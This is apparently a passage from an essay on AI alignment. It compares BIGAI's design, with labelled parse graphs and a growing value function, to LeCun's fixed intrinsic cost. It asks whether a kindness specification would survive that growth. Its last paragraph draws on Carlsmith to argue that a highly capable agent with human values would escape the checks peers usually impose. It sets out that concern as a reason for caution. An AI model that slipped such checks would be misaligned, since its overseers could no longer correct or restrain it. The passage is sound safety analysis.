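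BIGAI's agents are supposed to describe a scene in a parse graph with labelled people, objects and relations. A designer can then write a value function about "the baby" or even "the grandmother's divorce", as long as the graph contains it. This is an advantage over the hypothalamus, whose innate circuits have no labels to refer to. It makes half of Byrnes's puzzle easier, but deciding which state of the baby should count as good is as hard for BIGAI as for everyone else.

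In another respect, V is more vulnerable than LeCun's design because it grows. If LeCun's engineers found a way to specify kindness, they could write it into the intrinsic cost and it would stay there. BIGAI's engineers would need a specification that also survives the growth of V, or they would have to exempt it from that growth. They would also have to add it early, before an agent with only V₀ becomes skilled.

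A good human being is the best-known example of a kind agent, but giving a machine similar values may not be enough to make it safe. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the reasoning behind fears of AI tends to extend to people, since someone who distrusts any powerful agent with slightly different values ends up distrusting most of humanity too. That standard may be too strict, in which case a machine with decent human values would be good enough. But people with decent values are also kept in check by others of about the same strength, who can refuse, complain or call the police. An agent with human values and far greater skills would have fewer such checks on it, and BIGAI's theory sets no upper limit on U.
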